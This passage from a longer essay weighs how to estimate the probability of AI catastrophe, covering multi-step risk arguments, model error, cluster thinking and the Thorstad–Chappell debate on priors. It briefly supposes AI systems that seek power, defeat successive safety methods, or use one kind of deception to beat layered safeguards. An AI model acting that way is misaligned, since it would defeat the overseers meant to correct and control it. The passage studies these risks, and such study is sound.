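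The mistake was to use 50% for every step. Each step that happens is evidence for the gloomy view, so the probability rises to 82% for the second step, 89% for the third, and 90% each for the fourth and fifth. Multiplying 50% by those figures gives 30%, as it should.

The multiplication rule itself is sound, since it is a theorem of probability. Calling a calculation a multiple-stage fallacy is an objection only if the critic can identify a step that has the wrong probability or isn't needed. Carlsmith adds that squeezing an argument into fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. When a careful breakdown gives a low probability, the method may be biased or the outcome may be unlikely, and a fair-minded reader gives some credence to each explanation.

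### An argument over 2.6%

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk in stages in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He considered five ways humanity might escape, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed. He gave a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training doesn't, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and 20% that the systems couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances of failure, 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, gives a 2.6% chance that all five fail.

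He answered the charge of multiple-stage fallacy in advance. He said that he was explicitly assuming the earlier stages had failed, and that people also go wrong by forgetting to multiply the probabilities. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas a world that had built dangerous AI could still be saved.

In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies that stating this assumption isn't enough to avoid the mistake. The researcher objects most strongly to the blogger's taking an "outside view" of each step. The researcher's example is someone who knows nothing in particular about the year 2093 and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in that year. Repeating that vague guess for every year of a century produces a 63% chance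 of extinction. The researcher also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as a gradual loss of human influence, a single rogue system among many safe ones, or people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, to which the blogger had separately given an 8% chance.

The two figures of 70% look the weakest. If ordinary training had failed, AI would have proved harder to make safe than the blogger expected, which should lower his confidence in the better methods too. Systems that had defeated every safety method might also be good at avoiding near misses. Cutting the chance that better methods work to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown to 40%, raises the total from 2.6% to 6.5%. That is a real difference, but still far from the near-certainty that the book argues for. It would hardly change the blogger's advice, since he already considers 2.6% an insane risk to run and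 wants the world to do much more about it.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that would. Doom requires all four to fail. If each way has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. At 30% each it is 24%, and at 80% it is 0.16%.

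Each of the four stories faces challenges. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a scientific barrier less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement from countries and companies that each have reasons to continue. AI systems and people may compete for resources, and controlling increasingly powerful systems would require increasingly reliable safeguards. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that ruling out significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in these stories. In a reply, Svarc suggests a demanding test for that conclusion, which is whether the challenges give people reasons that make high confidence in each story unreasonable. An argument could show that a ban would be difficult without showing that it is unlikely.

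The change of framing affects what people take for granted more than it affects the arithmetic. Bentham's Bulldog's five stages are also survival stories, and he reached a lower figure than 6.25%. But a reader who assumes that humanity will carry on can feel safe after finding a few weak points in the case for doom. According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a decision-maker using the new method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for ways humanity could survive. They must then name what will save us and explain why it will work. Neither starting point is neutral, so both are worth trying.

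The survival stories depend on long chains too. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, and count the near-extinction of humanity and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. Small risks add up over such a period, and a steady risk of 0.1% a year would leave only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. But the risk may not be steady, and several safe centuries would be evidence that it was lower than people had feared. A pessimist who ignores this makes the same mistake as Silver, but in the opposite direction.

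Safety measures can also fail together. Engineers often compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, because a hole in one slice does no harm if the next slice covers it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends using several layers, since no single technique makes AI safe enough, but treats shared weaknesses as the central problem. Suppose three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is one in a thousand if the failures are independent, but could be close to one in ten if one kind of deception defeats them all.

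The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that people who estimate the risk by listing routes to doom will miss some and put it too low, while people who list routes to survival will miss some and put it too high. One easily overlooked route to survival is a world with many powerful AI systems, where the others would stop any one of them from taking over. Dung therefore recommends making both estimates and treating the first as a lower bound on the risk and the second as an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

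Carlsmith's 5% and the blogger's 2.6% fail this test. Carlsmith's figure is a lower bound for catastrophe by 2070, while the blogger's is an upper bound with no such deadline. Since they come from different people, this shows only that the two disagree. The test is more useful to someone who makes both estimates and finds that they clash. (Neither is a true bound if the numbers in it are badly wrong.)

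### When the whole framework may be wrong

So far the possible errors have been in the steps. But a person can also be wrong about the way the argument describes the problem, and no number inside the argument covers that possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of model error. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound:

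P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is an average of the risk if the argument is sound and the risk if it isn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

Suppose an argument gives a 5% chance of AI catastrophe, and you think there is a 60% chance that its framework is sound. The overall risk also depends on how likely catastrophe is if the framework is wrong. If that chance is 1%, the overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%. If it is 10%, the overall risk rises to 7%. So "the argument is probably flawed" is an incomplete reason to worry less, because doubting a framework moves you towards whatever you would believe without it. Some philosophers use this point to defend concern about AI.

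Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in tiny probabilities. If a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong and the risk is really one in a thousand, then the overall risk is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. A one in a thousand chance of a mistake is plausible. Research on medical papers suggests that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

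A chain of reasoning can go wrong in its theory, in a model built from that theory or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

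A longer chain has more steps where such errors can go unnoticed. Ord and colleagues discuss an argument of around 30 steps that a particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth, with a calculated risk of less than two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk. Five years after the collider began running, physicists found a gap in the reasoning. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that natural collisions were harmless, but nobody could have been around to observe the alternative. A corrected analysis still found the risk to be tiny.

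The formula also counts against confident pessimists. Someone whose argument gives a 95% chance of catastrophe, and who has the same 60% confidence in its framework, should put the overall risk at 57% if the risk is 1% when the framework is wrong, or at 61% if it is 10%. Similarly, a seemingly watertight proof of safety can't bring the risk down to one in a million if there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong and a 1% risk in that case, because the overall risk is then about one in a thousand.

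Several arguments can reduce this uncertainty if they don't all depend on the same assumption. The physicists who studied whether a later collider could create dangerous black holes gave three arguments that it could not. Any such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then the harmlessness of any that cosmic rays produce would show that the collider's were harmless too. If they lasted and could lose their charge, the survival of certain dense stars would rule out any that grow fast enough to be dangerous. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Five essays on AI catastrophe that all assume future systems will be single-minded planners don't support one another in this way, because they would all fail if that assumption were false.

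### Imprecise concepts and arguments far from experience

Another reason some forecasters who take AI risk seriously distrust long arguments is that the concepts in them are too imprecise to support the conclusions. For example, many people find the argument for taxing land compelling: the supply of land is fixed, so a tax on its value shouldn't reduce the amount available. This reasoning is valid for an ideal "land value", but it starts to fail when officials need an actual number, because they have to measure the value of a site separately from what the owner has built there, and people may respond to the way they do so.

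Words such as "intelligence", "goal" and "power" could cause the same trouble. Someone could accept "AI systems will seek power" while thinking of a program that takes extra computing time, and then find that a later step needs a program that overthrows governments. Carlsmith limits this problem by defining his systems carefully and attaching a dollar figure to the fourth premise, though he doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a prediction market. Early writers on AI catastrophe often pictured an ideal reasoner pursuing a fixed objective, and it isn't obvious how much of what they concluded applies to systems that learn from huge amounts of data. Even if an arbitrarily capable system would be dangerous, we still wouldn't know how dangerous the next few generations will be, and milder versions of the danger might appear first and give people time to respond.

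The forecasters' remedy is to ask whether the concepts are robust enough to support the inference, and what the risk would be if they weren't. This is the model-error formula again, and a person who applies it can still be quite concerned. They can distrust these chains of reasoning and reject estimates of 80%, yet still put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%.

Sceptics of long arguments sometimes cite Hume, who advises in *Of Commerce* that anyone making plans in politics, trade or business should never "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. But he goes on to say that on general subjects our speculations can hardly be too subtle, provided they are correct. He also thinks that people who reason too far are rarer and more useful than people who stop too soon, and that nobody should reject a principle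 merely because it is unusual.

The argument for AI catastrophe contains both kinds of reasoning. It rests partly on the general claim that power is useful for many different goals. It also includes the forecast that particular companies will deploy dangerous systems by 2070 and that governments will fail to contain them, which is the sort of prediction Hume warns against. He adds that foreign politics is especially hard to reason about because it depends on accidents and the whims of a few people. A few companies and governments control advanced AI too, so his advice gives readers reason to trust the general claim more than any dated forecast.

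Hume also held that people learn what causes what only from experience, and some sceptics conclude that armchair arguments for catastrophe deserve little weight. Inexperience counts equally against confident predictions of safety, but most detailed stories about the distant future turn out to be wrong, which favours the sceptics. Carlsmith takes this point seriously and says that his own picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go".

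### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, describes two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives recommend and gives more weight to perspectives that seem robust, meaning that further information would be unlikely to overturn them.

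Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the value of colonising space, cuts the estimate by 95% for uncertainty, cuts it several more times for other reasons, and still favours the space charity because the original estimate was so large. The cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in favour of the space charity, but doesn't let the size of the estimate decide the choice. The cluster thinker chooses the vaccination charity because it looks better run, experts prefer it, and charities like it have a better record.

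Cluster thinkers therefore limit how far any shaky argument can affect a decision, however dramatic its conclusion. They also tend to want stronger support for stranger recommendations, which Karnofsky calls "regression to normality". He thinks cluster thinkers make better decisions, partly because successful forecasters usually combine several models, and partly because one missing or misjudged step can ruin a long calculation. For instance, the economist Robin Hanson based a case for signing up for cryonics on ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely. If he should have given one of them a probability of one in 100,000, his estimate would be worthless.

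Cluster thinking is a method for choosing actions, and Karnofsky says that it doesn't turn uncertain probabilities into very low ones. A person could decide that Carlsmith's argument doesn't justify changing careers and still not think its conclusion is almost certainly false. Karnofsky also believes that sequence thinking is better for discovering new ideas and understanding a subject deeply, and that the world probably has a greater shortage of it. A society of cluster thinkers would make few foolish gambles, but it might be slow to notice a danger that had never occurred before.

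Cluster thinking is difficult to apply to AI. A cluster thinker might weigh Carlsmith's argument alongside divided expert opinion, the behaviour of present systems, and the long record of failed predictions of doom. But that record would look much the same just before a first catastrophe, and a person can slant the result by choosing which views to include. GiveWell's post suggests that to persuade an honest cluster thinker, an argument's defenders have to make it less uncertain, for example by getting the same answer from a separate line of evidence, and not just show that it has no visible flaw.

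### Habits that guard against both errors

Giving every step of a bold argument a moderate probability, such as 80%, can produce a very confident conclusion, even though each estimate seems humble. An argument with ten such steps has an 11% chance of being right, and one with twenty has about a 1% chance. Someone who wants to be humble about a long chain also has to compare the final number with a direct estimate of the same probability. If the two are far apart, one of them needs revising, and sometimes it is the one calculated from the steps.

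Before giving a probability to a late step, it helps to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened and ask what must have been true about the world for them to happen. A sceptic who does this may find that disaster no longer looks so unlikely. A pessimist should do the same with the routes to survival, by imagining that AI has behaved well for thirty years and asking whether the next year would still look so dangerous.

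People also tend to raise model error only against conclusions they dislike. A sceptic who says nobody can foresee the effects of advanced AI, and then puts the risk at one in a million, has exempted their own forecast from that doubt. So has a believer who dismisses every reassuring model as naive but treats an 80% chance of doom as solid. Writing down the risk that would remain if one's favourite framework were wrong makes this harder, because other people can question the number.

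Finally, it helps to know which steps affect the answer most. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington, 2026) presents an online tree of the ways AI might cause disaster, where readers can enter their own probabilities and see how much each assumption changes the total. With Carlsmith's figures, a reader who became certain of the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, would raise the total only from 5.1% to 5.4%. Becoming certain of the third, about how hard it is to build safe systems, would raise it to 13%, so the reader is likely to learn more by studying that premise.

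## What does humility require when evidence is thin and the stakes are high?

Sceptics about AI catastrophe often say that nobody can foresee what future machines will do, so humble people shouldn't predict disaster. Believers reply that nobody can rule disaster out either, so humble people shouldn't act as if it won't happen. Thorstad defends the sceptics' kind of humility. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends a version of the believers' kind in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), and the two have argued at length.

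### Owning a limitation

Whitcomb and colleagues define humility as noticing and owning one's limitations, having rejected several simpler accounts. Humility can't just be a low opinion of one's strengths, because a person can underrate his strengths and still be clueless about his weaknesses, or hostile to anyone who mentions them. It can't be a lack of interest in status either, because their fictional Professor P loves knowledge and never thinks about his reputation, but explains away every mistake that other people find in his work. Nor is it enough to judge correctly how well supported one's beliefs are, since someone could know that his opinions on foreign policy are wholly unjustified and still make pronouncements about it. A forecaster does much the same when he calls a number "very uncertain" and then uses it as if it had been measured.

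People who own a limitation believe that they have it, admit it when appropriate, care about it, and regret it without getting angry. Whitcomb and colleagues find it plausible that such people will defer to others who don't share the limitation, and will lose some confidence in a cherished belief when they learn of a reason to doubt it. Deferring is difficult with AI catastrophe because nobody has experience of the systems in question. Motive matters too. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a greedy manager who cultivates humility because his company rewards it. He really is humble, but his humility isn't an intellectual virtue because he doesn't care about the truth. The same is true of an expert who hedges every forecast only to escape blame.

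Peters, Turner and Battaly (2025) argue in *Intellectual Humility Without Open-Mindedness* that people can be humble without being willing to change their minds. Open-minded people engage seriously with other people's ideas and are willing to revise their own beliefs as a result, whereas humility is only a stance towards one's own limitations. One of their examples is Allison Gornik, a student who befriended Derek Black, a young white supremacist. She admitted that she couldn't answer his arguments, did a great deal of research, and helped to change his mind. She was humble about her skill in argument, but she was never willing to give up her belief that white supremacy is false.

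Peters and colleagues limit their case for this response to views that people know are false. Neither side of the AI debate has that kind of knowledge, so neither can use Gornik's example to justify being immovable. Their beliefs are more like a belief about who will win the next election, which Peters and colleagues give as an example of believing something without knowing it. Someone who admits how weak her grounds are for such a belief may well become less confident and more willing to revise it. If someone says that the future of AI is deeply uncertain, but no argument or evidence ever changes her estimate, her admission has little effect on her thinking.

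### Truth, noise and shared bias

In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad why he won't speculate about whether advanced AI would protect humanity from later dangers. He answered that every forecast mixes truth, random noise, and the biases of the forecaster and the forecaster's community, and that harder subjects produce more noise. If the truth has little influence on what people predict, he said, listeners should ignore almost everything they say. But he expects listeners to assume a philosopher's guess rests on reasons and evidence, so he prefers not to guess.

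A simple formula shows how much to discount a forecast. Measure distances in powers of ten, so that one in ten and one in 10,000 are three steps apart. Let T be how far the truth typically lies from your own prior, N the typical size of a forecaster's random error, and B the typical size of the bias that the forecaster's community shares. If these errors are independent and follow bell curves, you should move from your prior towards the forecast by this fraction of the distance:

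T² / (T² + N² + B²)

Suppose your prior for AI catastrophe is one in 10,000, and a forecaster says one in ten. If T is one step and N and B are two steps each, you should move a ninth of the way in log odds, to about one in 4,600. If 100 forecasters instead give an average of one in ten, their random errors mostly cancel but their shared bias does not, so you should move only to about one in 2,500. Without a shared bias, you should move almost all the way, to about one in 13. A hundred people who read the same websites can therefore be much less informative than a hundred who reached their views separately.

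Thorstad sees signs of problems in estimates of existential risk. Communities worried about such risks have shifted their views together, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and individual estimates in surveys are "all over the place". An average can hide that disagreement. If nine people put the risk at one in a million and a tenth person puts it at 10%, the average is about 1%. Thorstad also doubts that people who have forecast well over a year or two can do so over centuries.

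These are good reasons to distrust a published average, but not to think the risk is low. Suppose someone with a prior of 5% hears a sceptic put the risk at one in 10,000. With the same values of T, N and B, she should lower her estimate only to about 2.5%. Discounting a forecast moves each listener back towards their own prior, so a sceptic who wants to reach a very low number needs a separate argument for a very low prior.

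Thorstad is also careful about whose speculation he answers. He wrote about the singularity hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI could improve its own intelligence at an accelerating rate, because leading philosophers had defended it in academic books and articles. He doesn't write academic replies to forum posts. Pierson suggested that arguing with a mistaken community might help correct its bias, and that philosophers should examine ideas that guide billions of dollars in spending. Thorstad agreed that this work is important, and does some of it on his blog, but he thinks researchers should settle such questions in journals before taking them to the public.

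His own experience shows a weakness in this policy. Two journals had turned down his critical paper on power-seeking AI, and an editor at one worried that publishing even a criticism would give the arguments legitimacy. If sceptics wait for journal articles while editors avoid the subject, a shortage of good academic arguments is poor evidence that no good arguments exist.

Thorstad also says that many colleagues see his criticism as debunking conspiracy theories. People usually expect a humble person not to be haughty towards opponents. In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) replies to critics who think that defining humility as owning one's limitations leaves this out. He attributes some of this respect to other virtues, but argues that owning one's limitations, properly described, also involves how one treats other people. At the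 least, a philosopher who hasn't studied an argument should tell its defenders so before calling it a conspiracy theory.

### When is a claim extraordinary?

Thorstad's argument for starting with a low probability relies on the maxim, popularized by the astronomer Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Epistemics (Part 6: Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence)* (2023), he applies it to the claim that humanity faces a very high risk of existential catastrophe.

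Thorstad's main example of someone breaking the rule concerns monetary policy rather than AI. Yudkowsky once declared, relying largely on economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. When the bank loosened its policy in 2013 and the economy grew by about 2%, Yudkowsky took this as confirmation, and later used the episode to show that people can be too modest about their own judgement. Thorstad points out that the economy had already been growing before the change, apart from the recession after the financial crisis, and that growth did not visibly speed up afterwards. Even Scott Sumner, whose economics blog Yudkowsky had relied on, thought "trillions" was excessive. Thorstad grants that the policy may have been too tight, but objects that a few sentences about growth couldn't justify so much confidence in so large a claim.

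Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from the rules of probability. Raising a prior of one in a million to a credence of 1% takes evidence about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the prior is one in a hundred, evidence 100 times as likely raises the credence to about 50%. But the rules of probability don't determine which claims deserve a prior of one in a million. Deming (2016) observes that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that people have used the maxim to dismiss research on scientific anomalies and even to cast doubt on mainstream hypotheses supported by substantial evidence.

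When Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he means that it is implausible. He added that after about an hour of discussion, he and his opponents tend to agree that there isn't much evidence either way. They say their claims are plausible, he says they are crazy, and neither side has further reasons to give. He said that "all of the disagreement is about priors". The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence therefore can't show that AI catastrophe is improbable, because people have to decide how improbable it is before they can apply the maxim.

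Someone in 1750 who predicted trips to the moon and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and had little evidence. Pierson compared such true claims to needles in a haystack of false ones, and suggested that it might be important to search for them. Thorstad agreed that some implausible claims are true, but he doubts that people can tell which ones. This is the same worry Alexander had about convincing arguments. It gives people a reason to be slow to believe the claims they find, but they can still search for them.

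Thorstad does offer some reasons for a low prior. Species are hard to kill, and many last for millions of years. If a species lasts a million years on average, its risk of extinction is about one in 10,000 per century. He can name only one mammal that a disease has wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than that rat was, and can make vaccines.

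A long record of survival is good evidence about dangers that existed throughout it, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but much weaker evidence about a technology that nobody has built. Chappell points instead to earlier hominids, which fared badly after more intelligent competitors appeared. That comparison is also loose, since no hominid designed its successors. Choosing a different precedent can therefore lead to a very different prior, and a humble person would say how much of her estimate came from that choice.

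Thorstad also argues from dangers that have turned out to be smaller than people feared. Researchers who have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war generally think that none of them is likely to cause human extinction this century. Some people conclude that most of the remaining risk must come from AI and engineered diseases, which are harder to study. Thorstad thinks this follows only if we assume that the total risk is high. Suppose someone gives each of ten separate dangers a 1% chance of ending humanity, then learns that nine of them can't. She should lower her estimate of the total risk from nearly 10% to 1% rather than raise her estimate for the tenth danger.

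Thorstad also says that the estimate for the tenth should fall, because similar fears have already proved wrong. This is reasonable if the estimates came from the same people or the same style of argument. It's also relevant that humans could survive in remote places after a nuclear war. But the rarity of large asteroids is almost no evidence about whether AI systems will seek power, and hiding places are less useful against an intelligent opponent than against fallout.

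### Why one credible model can matter

People often choose the model they think most likely, work out how much is at stake if it is true, and ignore the other models. Chappell argues that this is a mistake, and one that people can make whatever their priors are. Even when a model deserves 99% credence and implies that little is at stake, he argues, the remaining 1% may matter more. His essay builds on Ord and colleagues' point that the chance of a mistake in an argument can matter more than the argument's estimate.

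He mainly disputes one of Thorstad's criticisms of longtermists, who think the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. Many longtermists accept the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Thorstad had argued in an academic paper that without this hypothesis, believing that the risk is high makes it hard to argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value. He also thought the hypothesis was probably false.

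For example, suppose humanity has a 20% risk of extinction this century. If the risk remains 20% in every later century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, and its chance of surviving 27 is only about 0.2%. Cutting this century's risk to 19% would add about five years to the expected length of the human future. But if the risk in every later century were only one in 500,000, the same cut would add about 5,000 centuries. Someone with a credence of only 1% in that safer future should value the cut at about 50 centuries, a thousand times its value if the risk were sure to stay at 20%.

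Chappell is right that the time of perils hypothesis can be very important even if it is probably false. But its importance depends on how improbable it is. If its probability were one in a million instead of 1%, it would add only about half a year to the value of the cut. Chappell accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small credence if they sincerely think it deserves one, and he dismisses "Pascal's muggers" on those grounds. (A Pascal's mugger is a stranger who promises an astronomical reward if you hand over your wallet, and hopes the size of the reward will make up for your doubts.) He also notes that a possible disaster of the same size could cancel out a possible benefit.

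In another essay, Chappell applies a similar idea to the risk of global catastrophe, from AI or another cause. He calls himself an agnostic and a non-expert. There are several ways to estimate the risk, such as looking at humanity's record of survival, asking specialists, or judging the arguments directly. Since he doesn't know which is best, he gives some credence to each. If someone gives 90% of her credence to approaches that put the risk this century at one in 10,000, and 10% to an approach that puts it at one in ten, her overall estimate is about 1%.

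Chappell leans towards a 1% chance of AI catastrophe, and considers anything from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for someone in his position. He admits that he basically made these numbers up and can't defend them robustly. He mainly argues that total complacency would require great confidence that every gloomy approach is wrong, which an agnostic doesn't have. He compares the situation to living near a nuclear power station. He would put the chance of a serious accident in his lifetime below one in a thousand, but would still want the station to employ safety engineers.

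Spreading credence among several approaches can ruin an estimate if even a small share goes to an extreme model. One critic of Chappell imagines asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. The force falls with the square of the distance, so the correct exponent is −2. If 60% of the children chose −2, 20% chose −20 and 20% chose −200, the average would be about −45. Even if the two wrong answers got only about 3% each, the average would be about −9. The weight given to an extreme model therefore needs support of its own. In the example of the agnostic, nearly all of the 1% comes from giving the gloomy approach 10% of her credence. If she gave it 0.1%, her estimate would be about one in 5,000.

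### The nontrivial probability gambit

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) complains that when longtermists are told a claim is implausible and has little evidence behind it, they often reply, without offering more evidence, that it surely has some nontrivial probability, perhaps 1%, and that this is enough because the stakes are so large. He accuses both Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog of arguing this way.

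Bentham's Bulldog takes an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ people in expectation. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives. He adds that even a one in a trillion chance that the number of happy minds could grow exponentially with the energy available would make the expected value far larger.

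Thorstad criticizes this reasoning by adapting an old reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because there is some chance that God exists and will reward believers infinitely. The "many gods" reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers, or one who spares only people named Carol, and anyone can go on inventing such gods. Thorstad similarly imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and another in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living things for a very long time. He calls this the naming game. Nobody can win it by thinking of more or larger possibilities, so people have to argue about which ones are likely.

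Most of these possibilities must also be extremely improbable, because they exclude one another. At most 100 incompatible futures can have a 1% chance each, and people can imagine far more than 100. Thorstad says he wouldn't hesitate to put the carol future below one in 10¹⁰⁰. He considers the time of perils less silly than that, but the versions behind the largest estimates of value combine several strong claims. The risk has to be very high now, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stay low for a million years or more. He doesn't find it obvious that the combination deserves a credence anywhere near 1%.

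The last of these claims doesn't require anyone to know today that the distant future will be safe, so it is less overconfident than it can look. The risk could fall gradually as humanity survives for longer. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in two in the second century from now, one in three in the third, and so on. If humanity gets through the first century, its chance of surviving to the end of the Nth is then one in N. The expected length of the future is infinite, even though no century is very safe until humanity has survived many others. The example shows that someone can believe in a long future without absurd confidence about any particular century, though it doesn't show that the risk will fall this way.

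Thorstad also objects to people using the gambit repeatedly. Suppose a way of reducing existential risk looks a million times better than giving money to the poor. If its defenders give a 1% chance each to the claim that the future will be enormous, the time of perils hypothesis, and their theory of decision-making, the advantage disappears, because 1% of 1% of 1% is one in a million. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes". Several objections can together defeat longtermism if each removes a few zeroes, even if none is enough alone.

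The same tactic makes it harder for longtermists to deny that they are gambling on tiny probabilities. Some philosophers think people should ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested one in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton prefers the much lower 5 in 10¹⁶. Multiplying eight separate 1% chances gives one in 10¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold.

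Shedding zeroes is a calculation done in stages, so anyone using it should watch for the errors that Yudkowsky accused Silver of making. For instance, someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis should also raise her estimate of the future population, because a very safe future would give humanity more time to grow.

Chappell replied in a comment on Thorstad's essay that Thorstad had misread him. He said he mainly wanted to explain how expected value works, and that 1% was an illustration for readers whose priors were close to his own, not an attempt to persuade anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. He had already mentioned cases like the many gods, in which an opposite possibility of the same size cancels the first. He doesn't think the carol future is nearly as credible as the time of perils.

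Chappell describes his own essay accurately. He allowed for vanishingly small credences, but objected that calling the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" doesn't show that it can be ignored. Thorstad replied that academic readers already understand expected value, and that he leaves out his own probabilities because his papers don't give enough grounds for them. His reply explains why he wrote as he did, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis can be ignored.

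Another reader of Thorstad's essay gave a reasonable answer to the naming game. People want to survive and may try to make the world safer, but hardly anyone wants endless carols, so the time of perils has some support that the carol future lacks. That support doesn't establish whether the probability of a time of perils is 1% or one in a million. The same reader suspected that Thorstad's figure was too low but was far from sure, and Chappell's essay wasn't meant to settle the matter. Chappell objects to his side having to produce extensive arguments while Thorstad's priors stand by default. Thorstad is right that a detailed claim about the next million years needs more support than a vague one, but he still has to explain why his own figure should be so low.

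### A real risk and an astronomical value

Most of this exchange is about the value of preventing extinction, which involves claims about millions of years and possibly trillions of people. Less of it is about how likely AI is to cause extinction, which depends on what might happen this century. Thorstad is sceptical of claims of both kinds, but an argument against one may not affect the other.

Someone could believe that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction this century and that later centuries will be just as dangerous. On that view, the risk is appalling, but preventing one extinction gives humanity only a few more centuries on average. Another person might think that AI is almost certainly safe and that the future, if humanity reaches it, will be enormous. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises criticisms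 of the second view, which don't bear on whether AI systems will seek power. The basic criticism is that longtermists expect far too many future people, partly because they neglect the dangers that remain after humanity avoids one extinction.

Even people who care most about the distant future disagree about how important preventing extinction is. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond existential risk* (2026) that reducing existential risk should not be the overwhelming priority, because people can also influence the long-term future in other ways, such as by affecting which values and institutions become permanent.

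A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone has reason to worry even without counting people who aren't yet born. About eight billion people are alive today, so a 5% chance of losing all of them means 400 million expected deaths. People routinely insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 5%, so it is a mistake to compare this level of concern with Pascal's wager. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% is an ordinary probability too, and critics have to dispute his premises or his numbers.

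Thorstad does dispute them, and he can fairly say that Chappell's point about expected value doesn't support a figure of 5%. "Nobody can rule it out" is as true of a one-in-a-billion risk as of a 5% risk. To defend 5%, believers need a detailed case like Carlsmith's, and some reason to trust it.

The disagreement over the size of the risk may still be smaller than it sounds. Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at about one in six. Thorstad is reluctant to give a number, but has said his would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower, or around one in 600. That is within the range Chappell considers reasonable for an agnostic. If the catastrophe were extinction, this would mean about 13 million deaths in expectation. AI would account for only part of that risk, and the estimate is very rough, but a government would normally still want to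 reduce such a risk if it knew how.

### Choosing what to do with an uncertain number

The chance that an action will prevent a catastrophe can be very small even when the risk of the catastrophe is large. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that spending a billion dollars carefully might have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Many safety rules in rich countries cost far more per life saved. The one in 100,000 figure is the weak part of the calculation, because nobody has a record of prevented AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

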